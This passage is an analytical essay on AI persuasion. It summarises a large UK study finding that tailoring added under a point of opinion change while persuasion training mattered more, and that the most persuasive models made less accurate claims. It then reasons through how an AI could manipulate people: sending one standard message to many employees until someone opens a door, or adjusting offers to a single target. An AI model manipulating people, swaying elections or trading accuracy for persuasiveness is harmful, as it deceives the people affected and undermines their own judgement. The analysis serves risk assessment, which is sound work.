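*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) measured how far the opinions of nearly 77,000 people in the UK moved when they discussed political issues with language models. Tailoring the conversation to the participant added less than one percentage point on average, far less than the total effect of a typical conversation. This was a modest test of the idea, often assumed in forecasts of AI manipulation, that an AI would need a detailed model of each target. Extra training for persuasion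 and better instructions to the model mattered more than tailoring. The most persuasive models tended to make many factual claims, and their claims also tended to be less accurate.

These models had only limited information about each person. Digital twins with similar information are poor at predicting how individuals differ, so the experiment can't show what a faithful model of Bob would add. The experiment does show that an AI can change many people's minds with arguments that would work about as well on someone else. An AI trying to influence an election may need only the average effect.

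Getting one particular person to do one particular thing is harder, but a manipulator can often choose the target. Suppose any of 1,000 employees could open a door, and the manipulator sends them all a standard message that has an independent 1% chance of persuading each one. The chance that at least one opens the door is more than 99.99%, even though the manipulator can't predict which one will.

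If Alice must target Bob, she can still watch his reactions and adjust. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Alice may not know what price Bob will accept, but she can raise her offer until he signs. She gives up secrecy, though, because Bob sees every offer and can show them to a lawyer.
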